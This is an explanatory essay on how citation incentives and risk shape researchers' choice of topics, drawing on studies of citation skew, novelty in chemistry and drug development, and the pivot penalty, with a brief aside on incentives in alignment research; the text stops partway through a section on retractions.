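# How citation incentives shape the choice of research topics, in science and in AI alignment

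## Playing safe and following fashion: two patterns in topic choice

A university may hire a researcher to study cancer or algebra, but it seldom tells them which protein or conjecture to pursue. Sociologists and economists of science call the researcher's choice "problem choice" or "topic choice". They study it because thousands of these choices together determine which questions get answered.

Scientists earn little or no money directly from a research paper. Their reward is recognition, which is usually measured by citations, or references to the paper in other people's later papers. Citations are easy to count, and committees that cannot judge the work themselves rely on the counts. If some topics bring more citations than others, researchers have a reason to prefer them, whether or not those are the topics where another researcher would help most.

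### From citations to careers

In 1963, Eugene Garfield's Science Citation Index, a printed directory of who had cited whom, first made it possible to count citations systematically. *Measuring Science* (Hager, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2024) uses gaps in the index's early coverage to measure how citation counts affected careers. The first edition listed citations that had appeared in 613 journals during 1961. The index then skipped 1962 and 1963, and it left out many journals for lack of computing power. A hiring committee could therefore look up a citation that a chemist's paper received in *Nature* in 1961, but not one it received there in 1962, although modern databases record both.

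Visible citations predicted scientists' careers better than invisible ones, which suggests that citations did more than accompany good work. Scientists at US universities who ranked ten percentiles higher in visible citations were in departments ranked 2.5 percentiles higher in 1969, compared with 0.6 percentiles for invisible citations. The same difference in visible citations raised the chance of promotion to full professor by 4.1 percentage points and made a grant from the National Science Foundation, a US government funder of research, 19% more likely. Invisible citations had no effect on promotion. The counts also did some good, particularly for highly cited scientists in low-ranked departments, because distant departments could now find them.

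Promotion policies today mention citations less often than publication counts or research funding. In *Regional and institutional trends in assessment for academic promotion*, Lim, D'Ippoliti and colleagues (2025) collected 532 policies for promotion to full professor, covering 121 countries. About 92% use some quantitative measure of research output, but only 27% name citations. Just over 60% name the number of publications, and 79% name research funding. Citations can still affect promotion indirectly, through the grants and reputation they help to bring. But counting papers also affects topic choice, because it favours topics on which the next paper is nearly certain.

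None of this proves that scientists pick topics with citations in mind, but Franzoni and Stephan (2021) argue in *Uncertainty and Risk-Taking in Science* that they do to some extent. They quote the computational chemist Richard Catlow, who started out in the 1970s with no real sense of how often others cited the work. Catlow said that following citations might have meant abandoning a field that is now central. This is one recollection, from someone whose choice turned out well, but it describes exactly how attention to citations could steer a scientist away from a topic.

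### Why averages mislead

Most claims about which research gets cited more are about averages, and the average is a poor guide to how many citations a given paper will receive. Bornmann and Leydesdorff (2016), in *Skewness of citation impact data and covariates of citation distributions*, examined nearly three million articles. The most cited tenth of articles from 2010 received almost half of all citations to articles from that year, with the share ranging from 40.6% in the agricultural sciences to 68.5% in the humanities. For articles from 1990, the top tenth received 57.6%, and the bottom half received less than 10%. Bornmann and Leydesdorff interpret the difference between the two years as a sign that attention has spread out. The comparison is a little unfair, because they counted citations up to the end of 2014 for both years, which gave the older articles' citation counts some twenty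 years longer to diverge.

Citations are similarly lopsided within single journals. The Scholarly Kitchen's *On Moose and Medians* (2016) gives the example of 228 articles that *eLife* published in 2013, which had a mean of 22.1 citations and a median of 15.5. A journal's impact factor, which many committees treat as a mark of quality, is a mean of this kind. According to *Impact Factor volatility to a single paper* (2019), in one journal out of ten, the three most cited papers raised the impact factor by more than 50%.

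A topic's average citation count can mislead someone deciding what to work on. Suppose ten papers on a new topic collect 200 citations, 155 for one paper and five for each of the others, while ten papers on an established topic collect twelve each. The new topic has the higher average, 20 to 12, but nine of its ten authors would have done better on the established one. Suppose also that the ten papers on the new topic came out of twenty attempts, and the other ten produced nothing publishable. The new topic's average per attempt is then 10, which is below the established topic's 12 if every attempt there succeeds. A citation database would show only the averages of 20 and 12, because it has no record of failed projects.

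A researcher can therefore have two reasons to avoid the new topic. The first is that the chance of failure lowers the average reward. The second is risk aversion, a preference for a surer reward over a gamble with the same average, which is easy to understand in someone who will have only one or two papers to show before a contract runs out.

### The essential tension

Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science, gave the classic account of the pull between the established and the new. He called it the "essential tension", because a successful scientist has to be both a traditionalist and an iconoclast. Students in a mature science learn by working through model problems whose solutions everyone accepts, and most of them go on to solve similar puzzles. Kuhn thought science could not change without this conservatism, because only people who know a tradition in detail, and expect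 it to work, will notice where it persistently fails.

Kuhn's claim was about how science advances, and it implies that much conventional work is healthy. Andersen (2024), in *Essential Tensions in Twenty-First-Century Science*, points out that the argument assumes individuals working inside isolated disciplines, which was true of past science. Writers since Kuhn have also located the tension in the individual career rather than the scientific community. *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2013) describes a traditional strategy that is very likely to produce publications and an innovative one that fails more often but occasionally brings fame.

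A researcher makes a conservative choice of topic by working on established questions, objects and methods, where a publishable result is likely. Novel work introduces objects or combinations absent from the earlier literature. Studies measure novelty in different ways. Some look for chemicals that no previous paper mentions, and others look for reference lists that combine journals never before cited together.

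Franzoni and Stephan give a good reason to distinguish risky research from novel research. In 1995 James Allison understood that blocking CTLA-4, a molecule that damps the immune response, might free the immune system to attack tumours. Over the next decade, other attempts to use the immune system against cancer went badly: vaccines did little, some antibodies caused life-threatening reactions, and drug companies lost interest. Allison carried on with a small biotechnology firm. The resulting drug, ipilimumab, won US approval in 2011, and Allison shared a Nobel Prize in 2018. The risk he took was to continue with the same idea, which a measure based on new combinations would have missed.

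### Old or new, crowded or empty

Complaints about topic choice often conflate the claim that researchers prefer established questions to novel ones with the claim that they cluster on the same questions. The first is about how a project relates to past work, and the second is about how many other people are doing similar work now. Either can be true without the other. Hundreds of specialists in a field might each work conservatively on a separate old problem, or half the field might rush to a topic that did not exist two years earlier.

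Crowding means that more researchers work on a topic than would best serve the field's goal. A large topic is not necessarily crowded, since it may merit the number of people working on it. One possible cause of crowding is herding, in which researchers choose a topic because others have chosen it, not on their own evidence of its worth. Shared tastes or shared information can also cause crowding without herding.

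An experiment with AI agents separates shared taste from herding more cleanly than field data can. Chupilkin (2026), in *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations*, gave 1,000 agents the titles and abstracts of 114 economics articles and asked each one which it would read in full. Half the agents saw how many earlier agents in their group had picked each article, and half saw no counts. In an average group without counts, 80% of selections fell on about 23 articles, which shows that choices can concentrate without herding. In groups with counts, the same share fell on about 13. Chupilkin then gave randomly chosen articles a head start of five fictitious selections, and agents picked those articles 60% of the time, against 14% for the rest. Because the articles were chosen at random, this difference is almost entirely herding. The agents were all copies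 of one model and so shared tastes from the outset, which means the proportions cannot be applied to human scientists. But with human scientists too, the concentration of work on a topic does not by itself show why they chose it.

Together, the two distinctions give four kinds of topic. In the table, "crowded" means that many people work on the topic, not necessarily too many.

| | Crowded | Empty |
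|---|---|---|
| **Old** | Human genes with a large literature before 2003 | Allison's approach to cancer in the lean years |
| **New** | COVID-19 in 2020; deep learning after 2012 | Promising gene targets for Alzheimer's disease that papers on the disease have yet to feature |

Research on human genes still concentrates on those that were already popular before the Human Genome Project finished in 2003, according to *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*. Importance explains part of this. *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* found that the most studied genes were three to five times more likely than the least studied to show certain signs of biological importance, such as a link to human traits in genome-wide surveys, but received about thirteen times the attention. Convenience may explain some of the rest. The popular genes tend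 to be active in more tissues, and *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility* suggests that such properties make them easier to study. Biologists who pick a gene because they expect the experiment to work may be playing safe, but they are not following fashion.

A US government programme has flagged certain genes as promising targets for Alzheimer's disease, but about 44% of them had never appeared in the title or abstract of a paper on the disease. These unstudied genes may be neglected problems, meaning problems that receive less work than their importance and tractability would justify. However, some may be unstudied because nobody yet has a way to study them.

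The usual picture of timid scientists leaves out topics that are both new and crowded. COVID-19 was entirely new, yet *The rapid, massive growth of COVID-19 authors in the scientific literature* reports that more than 700,000 scientists published on it. According to *How COVID-19 affected academic publishing*, journal articles on the disease averaged 16.0 citations, against 4.05 for other articles of the same period. A few very highly cited articles account for much of that average, so a cautious researcher would learn more from the share of articles cited at least once, which was 63.9% for COVID-19 and 53.4% for the rest. For those who got published, then, the topic improved the odds of receiving some recognition as well as the odds of receiving a great deal. The rush was not necessarily a mistake, since the world badly needed the answers.

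Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, is a less extreme example. It took over machine learning after a network called AlexNet won a striking victory in image recognition in 2012. Bao, Lu and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, followed 5,359 researchers who had published at two leading conferences in the decade before. After the shift, those who stayed close to their own earlier work published more papers, but the papers ranked lower in citations. Papers on growing topics ranked higher. Staying was therefore the safer choice for a researcher who needed a long list of papers, but one who needed citations was safer moving towards the new methods along with everybody else.

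Crowded topics carry risks. Rivals may publish first, and Franzoni and Stephan argue that small successes and failures affect reputations more where many people work. Even so, a fashionable topic offers a new entrant readers, reviewers who understand the work, and future papers that could cite it, all of which an old, deserted topic lacks. Paying for novelty to make a field less conservative will therefore also make it more crowded if everyone takes the money to the same new topic.

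### Alignment research and the question of lost value

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and how to find out when they do not. Much of it belongs to an agenda, a line of research with a shared method and a shared account of how it would reduce risk. In one agenda, researchers try to read a language model's internal activity with sparse autoencoders, small networks that break the activity into many simpler parts. Citations matter in alignment, as in other fields, but they are only part of the reward. Much of the work appears first on online forums, where votes and comments help established researchers notice newcomers. Fellowships pay for a first few months of research, often under a mentor who already has an agenda, and the large AI laboratories offer jobs. A topic that would earn few citations may therefore still be a sensible choice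 for someone who wants to be hired.

In both science and AI alignment, the main question is whether citation incentives move researchers away from the work that would do the most good. Popular topics may bring greater rewards because they matter more, so neither those rewards nor the number of researchers they attract can settle the question. One would have to show that the rewards drew in more researchers than the topic's merits alone would have, and that the work those researchers would otherwise have done was worth more than what they added to the popular topic. The second claim is harder to establish because work that nobody did has no papers or citations to count.

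## Does novel research earn enough citations to justify the risk?

Novel papers earn more citations on average than conventional ones, but the extra citations have to make up for the projects that never produce a paper. Foster and colleagues examined this tradeoff in the biomedical chemistry literature (*American Sociological Review*, 2015) and concluded that a researcher who only wants citations would probably do better with conventional work. They based this partly on counts from millions of published papers and partly on a judgement about projects that never became papers.

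### Turning chemistry into a network

The US National Library of Medicine runs MEDLINE, a database of biomedical abstracts, and labels many of them with the chemicals they concern. Foster and colleagues took 6,455,756 abstracts from 1934 to 2008 that had at least two of these labels. They linked two chemicals whenever both appeared in the same article, and kept the link for all later years. By 2008 the network had 181,078 chemicals and nearly 85 million links. The library introduced the labels only in 1980, so the analysis concentrates on 1983 to 2008.

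Some chemicals appear together so often that they form clusters, which roughly correspond to subfields. Foster and colleagues found these clusters with an algorithm based on a random walk, which groups chemicals together if a walker following links at random tends to linger among them. They then classified each link in a new article as one of five strategies.

| Strategy | The chemicals | The link |
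|---|---|---|
| Jump | At least one is new to the network | New |
| New consolidation | Both known, in the same cluster | New |
| New bridge | Both known, in different clusters | New |
| Repeat consolidation | Both known, in the same cluster | Already in the network |
| Repeat bridge | Both known, in different clusters | Already in the network |

A 2007 article, for example, showed that a small protein fragment called NAP protects neurons against kainic acid, a nerve poison. Both substances already belonged to a cluster related to neurobiology, but no earlier article had linked them, so the link was a new consolidation.

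Two chemicals in the same abstract may have no interesting relationship. One may be the drug under study and the other an anaesthetic given to rats in the experiment. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that they count such incidental pairs as relationships and miss any chemical the library did not label. Their categories also differ from the everyday sense of novelty. A jump may be the discovery of a receptor or the synthesis of a new compound, and some chemists routinely make new compounds. A brilliant experiment on two familiar molecules counts as a repeat.

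### Six old links for every new one

Of the links between chemicals from 1983 to 2008, 85.8% are repeats, 12.4% are new links between known chemicals, and 1.8% are jumps. UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015) describes scientists as six times more likely to do repeat research than studies that create new links, but the six-to-one ratio compares links, not studies. A paper that mentions ten chemicals contributes 45 links, of which 44 can be repeats and one new.

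The split between familiar and novel work is less lopsided when counted by paper. *Pressure to 'publish or perish' may discourage innovative research, study suggests* (2015), a statement from the University of California, Los Angeles, reports that more than 60% of papers contained no new connection, which leaves fewer than 40% that added something to the network. Researchers in this field are conservative, but many mix some novelty into mostly familiar work.

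The mix hardly changed over 25 years, even though opportunities for new links grew. The number of distinct chemicals in the labels rose about tenfold between 1980 and 2008. Untried pairs of chemicals outnumbered known links by 22 to 1 in 1983 and by 188 to 1 in 2008. Foster and colleagues take the stable mix as a sign that scientists were not responding to the growing opportunities.

To put a number on this, they fitted a model in which an imaginary average scientist picks links at random. The chance of picking a given kind of link depends on how many such links are available and on how strongly the scientist prefers that kind. The chance of a repeat, for instance, is

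ρR / (νN + ρR + J)

where R, N and J are the numbers of available repeats, new links and jumps, and ρ and ν are the preferences for repeats and new links, relative to jumps. A link that has already appeared 3,000 times counts 3,000 times in R, because a scientist is that much more likely to come across it. The fitted preference for repeats rose sharply over the period compared with the preference for new links. Among new links, the preference for consolidations over bridges also grew, though it may have levelled off.

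The model fits the data well, but it treats every untried pair as an opportunity. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of chemicals, so ten times as many chemicals make about a hundred times as many pairs. Most of those pairs are surely not worth an experiment, and nobody would expect the number of scientists to grow a hundredfold to test them. Foster and colleagues reply that even if researchers could safely dismiss the vast majority of pairs, they would still miss opportunities among the rest. That is plausible, but we cannot establish it by counting pairs.

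A companion study from the same group gives it some support. According to the University of Chicago statement, the study used a supercomputer to compare thousands of research strategies by how many experiments they needed to uncover new knowledge. As a field matured, the more efficient strategies involved more risk and more distant connections. Scientists did the opposite, concentrating increasingly on well-studied, central molecules.

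Researchers' preferences are also hard to infer from published links, because failed attempts don't appear in the literature. If 20 jumps succeed, the literature shows 20 whether researchers attempted 25 or 100. Jumps could be rare because researchers are timid or because many attempts fail, and these explanations have very different implications for whether jumping is a good idea.

### What the rarer strategies earn

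Foster and colleagues counted the citations that papers from 1983 to 2002 received in the three years after publication. About two-thirds of the articles had a usable citation record. Papers that included rarer kinds of link were cited more. When one strategy was a tenth as common as another, papers using the rarer one received 2.26 more citations on average.

The rarity of a strategy explained 29% of the variation among 100 citation averages, one for each of the five strategies in each of the twenty years. That figure is a poor guide to how well rarity would predict a single paper's citations, which also depend on luck, the journal and the authors' standing. The year of publication explained more of the variation, 52%, because papers in later years received more citations in general.

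The comparison also does not show that a given researcher would gain 2.26 citations by switching to a rarer strategy. Well-equipped laboratories and well-known scientists may do more novel work, and their papers might attract citations whatever the topic. A paper that mentions many chemicals also has more chances to include at least one new pair, and it may earn more citations because it reports more work. Foster and colleagues found that the pattern held under different definitions of subfields and different statistical treatments of the citation counts, but those checks do not separate the effect of novelty from the effect of who pursues it.

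Rarer strategies also had more variable citations, from which Foster and colleagues infer that novel papers are more likely both to be ignored and to have great impact. *Bias against Novelty in Science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan) also reports a larger spread, along with slower recognition, which a three-year count would partly miss. But a larger spread does not by itself mean that more papers are neglected. Groups of papers with a higher average citation count usually have a larger spread as well, because a few highly cited papers raise both. Foster and colleagues also report that their result holds for median citations. If the typical paper with a rare strategy is cited more than the typical conventional one, it is not obvious that it runs a greater risk of neglect.

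### The break-even calculation

To account for projects that fail, Foster and colleagues sorted whole papers instead of links. A "repeat" paper has no new links, a "new" paper has at least one new link but no new chemical, and a "jump" paper has at least one new chemical. Repeat papers averaged 8.38 citations, new papers 11.00 and jump papers 12.90.

The expected number of citations from a project is its chance of publication multiplied by the average for published papers of its kind. A jump and a repeat are therefore equally good bets when

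p(jump) × 12.90 = p(repeat) × 8.38

where p is the chance of publication. Dividing 8.38 by 12.90 gives 0.65, so a jump pays if its chance of publication is at least 0.65 times that of a repeat. For a new project the figure is 0.76.

Suppose a repeat project has a 0.8 chance of publication and a jump has a 0.5 chance. The expected number of citations is 0.8 × 8.38 = 6.70 for the repeat and 0.5 × 12.90 = 6.45 for the jump, so the repeat is slightly better. If the jump's chance of publication rises to 0.55, its expected citations rise to 7.10 and it becomes the better choice.

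Foster and colleagues could not observe which of these cases is closer to the truth, because their data included only successful papers. They thought it implausible that a jump is only 35% less likely to succeed than a repeat, or a new project only 24% less likely, so they judged that repeating very probably earns the most citations.

A shortfall of 35% can correspond to a much higher failure rate. If 80% of repeat projects reach publication, jumps can fail 48% of the time and still break even, which is 2.4 times the failure rate of repeats. If 95% of repeat projects reach publication, jumps can fail 38% of the time, nearly eight times as often as repeats. In a field where a competent conventional project almost always yields some sort of paper, it is far from clear that novel projects fail more often than this break-even rate.

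The calculation also leaves out time. Foster and colleagues mention Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and Frederick Sanger's work on DNA sequencing as examples of risky research that involved long periods of apparent unproductiveness. If a jump takes 50% longer than a repeat, a researcher who wants the most citations per year needs 50% more citations from it. The break-even figure then rises from 0.65 to 0.97, which leaves almost no room for extra failures.

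However, a failed project can still be of some use, which makes the risk easier to justify. A chemist who tries to characterise a new compound and fails may have enough data for a paper on a familiar one. If the jump again has a 0.5 chance of success, and half of the failures end in an ordinary repeat paper, the expected total is 6.45 + 0.25 × 8.38, or about 8.5 citations, compared with 6.70 for the repeat project. A researcher with a good fallback can therefore accept a much higher chance that the main idea fails. MEDLINE would record the salvaged paper as a repeat, with no trace of the more ambitious plan.

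### Where variance comes in

Summaries of the study often confuse two risks of novel research, the chance of ending up without a paper and the variance in citations among published papers. Only the first enters the break-even calculation, where it counts against novel work. Foster and colleagues explicitly assume a researcher who is neutral about risk and cares only about the average, so a paper certain to earn 12.90 citations is worth exactly as much as one equally likely to earn none or 25.80. UChicago Medicine mentions the "broader variance in citations" of innovative papers and soon afterwards reports the argument that the extra rewards do not balance the greater risks of innovative research. A reader could easily conclude from this that the rewards fall short because citations are so unpredictable.

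Variance matters to a risk-averse researcher. Valuing a paper by the square root of its citations is a simple way to represent risk aversion, because each further citation then adds less than the one before. If every published paper earned the average for its kind, a repeat paper would be worth √8.38 = 2.89 and a jump paper √12.90 = 3.59. To be worth attempting over a repeat, a jump would need at least 2.89 / 3.59, or about 0.81, of the repeat's chance of publication. The jump with a 0.55 chance, which beat the repeat for a risk-neutral researcher, would be worth 1.98 to a risk-averse one, against 2.32 for the repeat.

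The same method works for other attitudes to citations. The table gives the lowest chance of publication, as a fraction of a repeat project's chance, at which a novel project is worth the risk.

| How the researcher values a paper | New project | Jump project |
|---|---|---|
| By the square of its citations | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| By its citations | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| By the square root of its citations | 0.87 | 0.81 |
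| All papers equally | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The bottom row describes a researcher whose employer only counts papers. Such a researcher gains nothing from extra citations, so novel work is worthwhile only if it is at least as likely as conventional work to be published. Since promotion policies mention the number of publications more than twice as often as citations, many researchers may be closer to this row than to the one Foster and colleagues analysed.

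These figures still ignore the spread of citations among published papers, which makes jumps less attractive to a risk-averse researcher. Suppose half of jump papers earn 4 citations and half earn 21.8. The average is still 12.90, so nothing changes for a risk-neutral researcher. But the average square root falls from 3.59 to 3.33, and the break-even figure for a jump rises from 0.81 to 0.87, if a repeat paper reliably earns its 8.38. So the common account is partly right, provided that researchers are risk-averse. They may have reason to be. Gross and Bergstrom argue in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science* that science discourages risk partly because nobody else can observe how much risk or effort went into a project.

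### How often does novel work fail?

The break-even calculation needs a failure probability, and scientific journals' files are the obvious place to look for one. Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022) obtained files from 49 journals in the life and physical sciences, including *Cell*, for *Is novel research worth doing?*. They measured novelty by unusual combinations of journals in a manuscript's reference list. The journals accepted 32% of manuscripts on average, and accepted the most novel fifth 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth.

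This is evidence against the idea that novel papers fail mainly at the journals, but it doesn't measure how often novel projects fail. Most of the novelty scores came from the published versions of manuscripts, so a rejected manuscript usually entered the analysis only if it was later published elsewhere. About half of the manuscripts that *Cell* rejected are missing for this reason. Projects that never produced a manuscript are also missing, and these are likely to include many experiments that didn't work. If novel projects do fail much more often than conventional ones, most of the difference probably arises in the laboratory.

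Failures are better documented in drug development. In *Missing Novelty in Drug Development* (2022), Krieger, Li and Papanikolaou measured how much of its chemical structure each new drug candidate shares with the most similar earlier candidate. More than 15% of candidates share over 80% of their structure with an earlier one. The US Food and Drug Administration eventually approved 18% of all candidates. Among drugs of similar age from the same firm and for the same disease, an increase in novelty of one standard deviation went with an approval rate 4.4 percentage points lower, a drop equal to about 24% of the average rate.

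The drug data show that novelty can add a substantial risk of failure, even among projects at the same firm. The extra risk arises fairly early, since novelty made no significant difference to approval among drugs that reached the last phase of clinical trials. The 24% in the drug data is not comparable to the shortfall at which a new project breaks even in the citation study, which is also 24% by coincidence. Approval is a much harder test than publication, a failed drug can still yield papers, and one standard deviation of structural novelty does not correspond to the difference between a repeat and a new project.

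Krieger and colleagues also checked whether the rewards made up for the failures. Drug firms patent a molecule long before they know whether it works, so the stock market's reaction to a patent already reflects the chance that the drug will fail. By this measure, patents on drug candidates one standard deviation more novel were worth about 10% more. On average, the rewards of novel drugs therefore made up for their higher failure rate, yet firms kept developing derivative ones.

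Promising novel candidates may be hard to find, or firms may avoid them because they are risky. To test for risk aversion, Krieger and colleagues studied the expansion of Medicare, the US health insurance scheme for older people, to cover prescription drugs. The change, which passed in 2003, raised profits on some firms' existing products more than on others'. Firms that gained more went on to develop more novel candidates, but not more close copies. The increase included drugs for children and young adults, whom the new coverage did not help. Among listed firms, the response was strong in those that had been short of cash and absent in those with plenty, as we would expect if firms had been avoiding novel drugs because they could not comfortably absorb a failure.

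A scientist on a temporary contract is in a similar position to a firm short of cash, but can run fewer projects at once and has fewer ways to spread the risk. Foster and colleagues explained scientists' conservative choices by arguing that novel work has a lower average reward. In drug development, novel work has a higher average reward, yet firms still avoid some of it. The citation study doesn't include a failure probability for academic projects, so we can't tell from its data which pattern holds in academic science.

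### Gambling on lasting fame

If repeating known links is the best way to collect citations, it is odd that so many papers contain something new. Foster and colleagues looked for an explanation in rewards that ordinary citation counts do not capture. They listed 137 prizes in biology, medicine and chemistry, and gathered 241,176 articles that 7,594 winners wrote in the thirty years before their awards. They then compared the links in these articles with those in the literature as a whole, and did the same for the most cited articles.

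Both groups contained more jumps and more new consolidations than the literature as a whole. The differences were small in absolute terms, because such links are rare everywhere, but substantial in proportion. Winners of the twelve most prestigious awards, including the Nobel Prizes in chemistry and in physiology or medicine, introduced new chemicals and made new links within a cluster more often than typical scientists did. Joining distant fields was not the main way they stood out. Foster and colleagues suggest that a new link within a cluster attracts attention because an established community already cares about the chemicals on both sides of it.

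The prize data probably understate the difference. Errors in matching names will mostly have added articles by ordinary scientists to the winners' records, which makes the winners look more ordinary than they were.

From this, Foster and colleagues conclude that some scientists accept a worse average return for a small chance of extraordinary recognition. In *Pressure to 'publish or perish' may discourage innovative research, study suggests*, Foster calls this "playing for posterity". Valuing a paper by the square of its citations roughly captures this attitude, because it gives great weight to a huge success. A jump is then worthwhile even if its chance of publication is only 0.42 times that of a repeat. Now suppose instead that a repeat has a 0.8 chance of publication and a jump only 0.4, so that the jump earns about 1.5 fewer citations on average. If the jump also adds a one-in-a-thousand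 chance of a major prize, it is worthwhile for anyone who values that prize at more than about 1,500 citations, as plenty of scientists presumably do.

The gamble is a reasonable explanation, but the prize data do not establish it. Prize winners did more novel work, but measuring how much novel work improves the odds of a prize would also require counting the scientists who did just as much of it and won nothing. Prize committees also look for original discoveries, so novelty and prizes would be linked to some extent even if no scientist considered posterity when choosing a project.

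The prize winners may also have done novel work because they were good at it, rather than as a gamble. The break-even calculation assumes the same failure probability for everyone, but a scientist with a good laboratory and good judgement might succeed with jumps nearly as often as with repeats. If their chance of success with a jump is 0.9 times their chance with a repeat, novel work is the better choice on citations alone, even for a risk-averse researcher who values a paper by the square root of its citations. Scientists without these advantages would do better to repeat. The literature would then contain both kinds of work, and prize winners would do more of the novel kind, without anyone accepting fewer citations on average for a chance at fame.

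Foster and colleagues leave open whether high achievers start more risky projects, are more far-sighted, or are luckier. Telling these explanations apart would take a record of the projects that prize winners and their less celebrated colleagues began, including the ones they gave up.

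## Late recognition and the cost of changing subject

Novel work that succeeds can still do little for a career if its citations arrive after the hiring committee has met. When researchers change subject, their papers tend to earn fewer citations even in the long run. Both patterns give researchers a reason to stay with what is familiar, but a paper can be unfamiliar to its field or only to its author. A statistician's routine forecast of malaria cases may be ordinary malaria research but a complete change of subject for the statistician, while a malaria specialist can try a method new to the field without changing subject.

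### New pairs of journals

*Bias against Novelty in Science* studies research that is new to the field. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan examined the journals in the reference list of every 2001 research article in Web of Science, a large citation database. If a paper cites a soil science journal and a robotics journal, and no earlier paper has cited both, the pair is new. A paper's novelty score gives more weight to new pairs that are harder to make, so soil science with robotics counts for more than two soil science journals that had never been cited together.

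About 11% of papers contained a new pair, and the spread of their citations was about 15% wider than for other papers. Highly novel papers, those with more new pairs or more distant ones, had about 40% higher odds of being among the most cited 1%. The absolute gain is still small. If a comparable conventional paper has a 1% chance of reaching that group, a highly novel one has about a 1.4% chance.

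The advantage also depends on the citation window, the number of years after publication in which citations are counted. Novel papers were less likely than others to be among the most cited over a short window, and became more likely only over a long one. Highly novel papers were also more likely to inspire later papers that became highly cited, an effect that the original paper's citation count doesn't include.

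Novel papers received significantly more citations than other papers did from outside their own field, but not from within it. This may help explain the delay in recognition, since readers in another discipline probably take longer to come across a paper. Citations from other fields are also less useful to someone looking for a job, because the people hiring usually belong to the home field.

In Foster and colleagues' study, papers with rarer chemical links were ahead in citations within three years, so novelty does not always mean a long wait for recognition. New links within a subfield have a ready audience, whereas a paper that joins soil science to robotics may have to find one. If papers on new chemicals also keep collecting citations for longer, counting citations over a longer period would lower the chance of publication that such projects need to break even.

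### What a committee sees after two years

The table gives invented citation totals for a conventional paper that attracts readers at once and then fades, and for a successful novel paper that starts slowly.

| Years since publication | Conventional paper | Novel paper |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1 |
| 3 | 16 | 3 |
| 5 | 25 | 13 |
| 7 | 30 | 30 |
| 10 | 34 | 54 |

If a researcher on a three-year contract publishes a paper at the end of the first year, it has two years to collect citations before the contract ends. By then the novel paper has one citation and the other has ten, and the committee compares those counts. The novel paper catches up after seven years, when the researcher who wrote it may have left research.

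Plenty of papers with one citation after two years never get many more, and the committee cannot tell them from late successes by the count alone, so it is not necessarily being careless. For a senior scientist, the committee could look at older papers over a longer window. A postdoc has no older papers, so the committee would have to read the work or ask someone who has read it.

Evaluators often judge a paper by its journal because the paper is only a few months old and has hardly any citations yet. Novel papers do badly here too, since they appeared in journals with impact factors about 18% lower than expected. An impact factor counts one year's citations to articles from the previous two years, so an editor who wants to raise it gains nothing from a paper that isn't cited until its sixth year.

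We do not know how far editors act on this, but novel manuscripts had a higher acceptance rate in Teplitskiy and colleagues' data, which does not suggest hostility. Researchers may choose to send novel papers to less prominent journals, or few prominent journals may cover both of the subjects that a novel paper combines.

### Measuring a change of subject

Novelty for the author is the subject of a 2025 study in *Nature* by Hill, Yin and colleagues, *The Pivot Penalty in Research*. A pivot is a move by a researcher away from the subject of their own earlier work. To measure it, Hill and colleagues compare the journals that a new paper cites with those that its author cited over the previous three years:

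pivot = 1 − (n · p) / (|n| |p|)

Here n lists how many times the new paper cites each journal, and p does the same for the author's past papers. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, a standard measure of similarity. A paper that cites the same journals as before in the same proportions has a pivot of 0, and one that cites none of them has a pivot of 1. If an author's earlier references were split equally between journals A and B, a new paper that splits its references equally between B and C has a pivot of 0.5. For a paper with several authors, the score is the average of their individual pivots.

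Three researchers who wrote about COVID-19 in 2020 illustrate the scale. One had studied coronaviruses in camels and then isolated the new virus, a pivot of 0.18. Another had studied immune responses to HIV and influenza and then worked on a COVID-19 vaccine candidate, a pivot of 0.51. The third had modelled urban crime and then turned to forecasting the epidemic, a pivot of 0.95.

### The pivot penalty

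Hill and colleagues sorted 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015 into twenty equal groups by size of pivot. They counted a paper as a hit if it was in the top 5% by citations for its field and year. The working-paper version, Hill, Yin and colleagues (2024), *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology*, reports that the hit rate fell steadily as pivots grew, from 7.4% in the group with the smallest pivots to 2.2% in the group with the largest.

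Better researchers might pivot less, so Hill and colleagues also compared each researcher's papers with one another. A researcher's lowest-pivot papers were 2.1 percentage points more likely to be hits than their other work, and their highest-pivot papers were 1.8 points less likely. The penalty is smaller within individual careers, but most of it remains.

Unlike novel papers, high-pivot papers do not catch up over time. The penalty was similar whether Hill and colleagues counted citations over two, five or ten years. Low-pivot papers were also three to seven times more likely to be among the most cited, at thresholds from the top 10% to the top 0.1%. A large pivot therefore doesn't typically offer researchers a better chance of a very highly cited paper in exchange for a lower average.

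Preprints, which researchers post before a journal accepts them, are one of the few records of manuscripts that never get published. Among about a million preprints from 2015 to 2018, nearly all of those with the smallest pivots were published within five years, but only two-thirds of those with the largest were. If two-thirds of high-pivot manuscripts are published and 2.2% of those become hits, each high-pivot manuscript has about a 1.5% chance of becoming a hit. The chance for each project must be lower still, since some projects never produce a manuscript.

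Reputation explains part of the penalty. A known name may attract citations from colleagues who would overlook the same person's work in a new area. When Hill and colleagues compared papers by the same author in the same journal, which reach roughly the same readers, the penalty was about a quarter smaller. But even researchers in their first three years of publishing, who have little reputation to lose, faced a penalty.

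Novelty alone also doesn't explain the penalty. Papers from large pivots tend to cite unusual combinations of journals, but mainly they lack a grounding in conventional ones. Earlier research found that the most cited papers usually have a few unusual combinations in a largely conventional reference list. Among papers from 2010 of middling conventionality, a complete pivot was associated with a hit rate 10.1 percentage points lower. Adjusting for the novelty and conventionality of each paper's combinations changed the estimate only to 9.8 points. The natural explanation is that newcomers to a subject know less about it, which would also fit the finding that the penalty has grown over time in 88% of fields as knowledge has become more specialised.

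### Retractions and the pandemic

People who pivot may differ from people who don't in unmeasured ways. A researcher might change subject because they have run out of ideas. Hill and colleagues therefore looked for events that pushed people to change subject, and used the retractions of 13,455 papers. They followed scientists who had cited one of these papers before its retraction but had not written it, and compared them with similar scientists who had cited other papers from the same journal and year.

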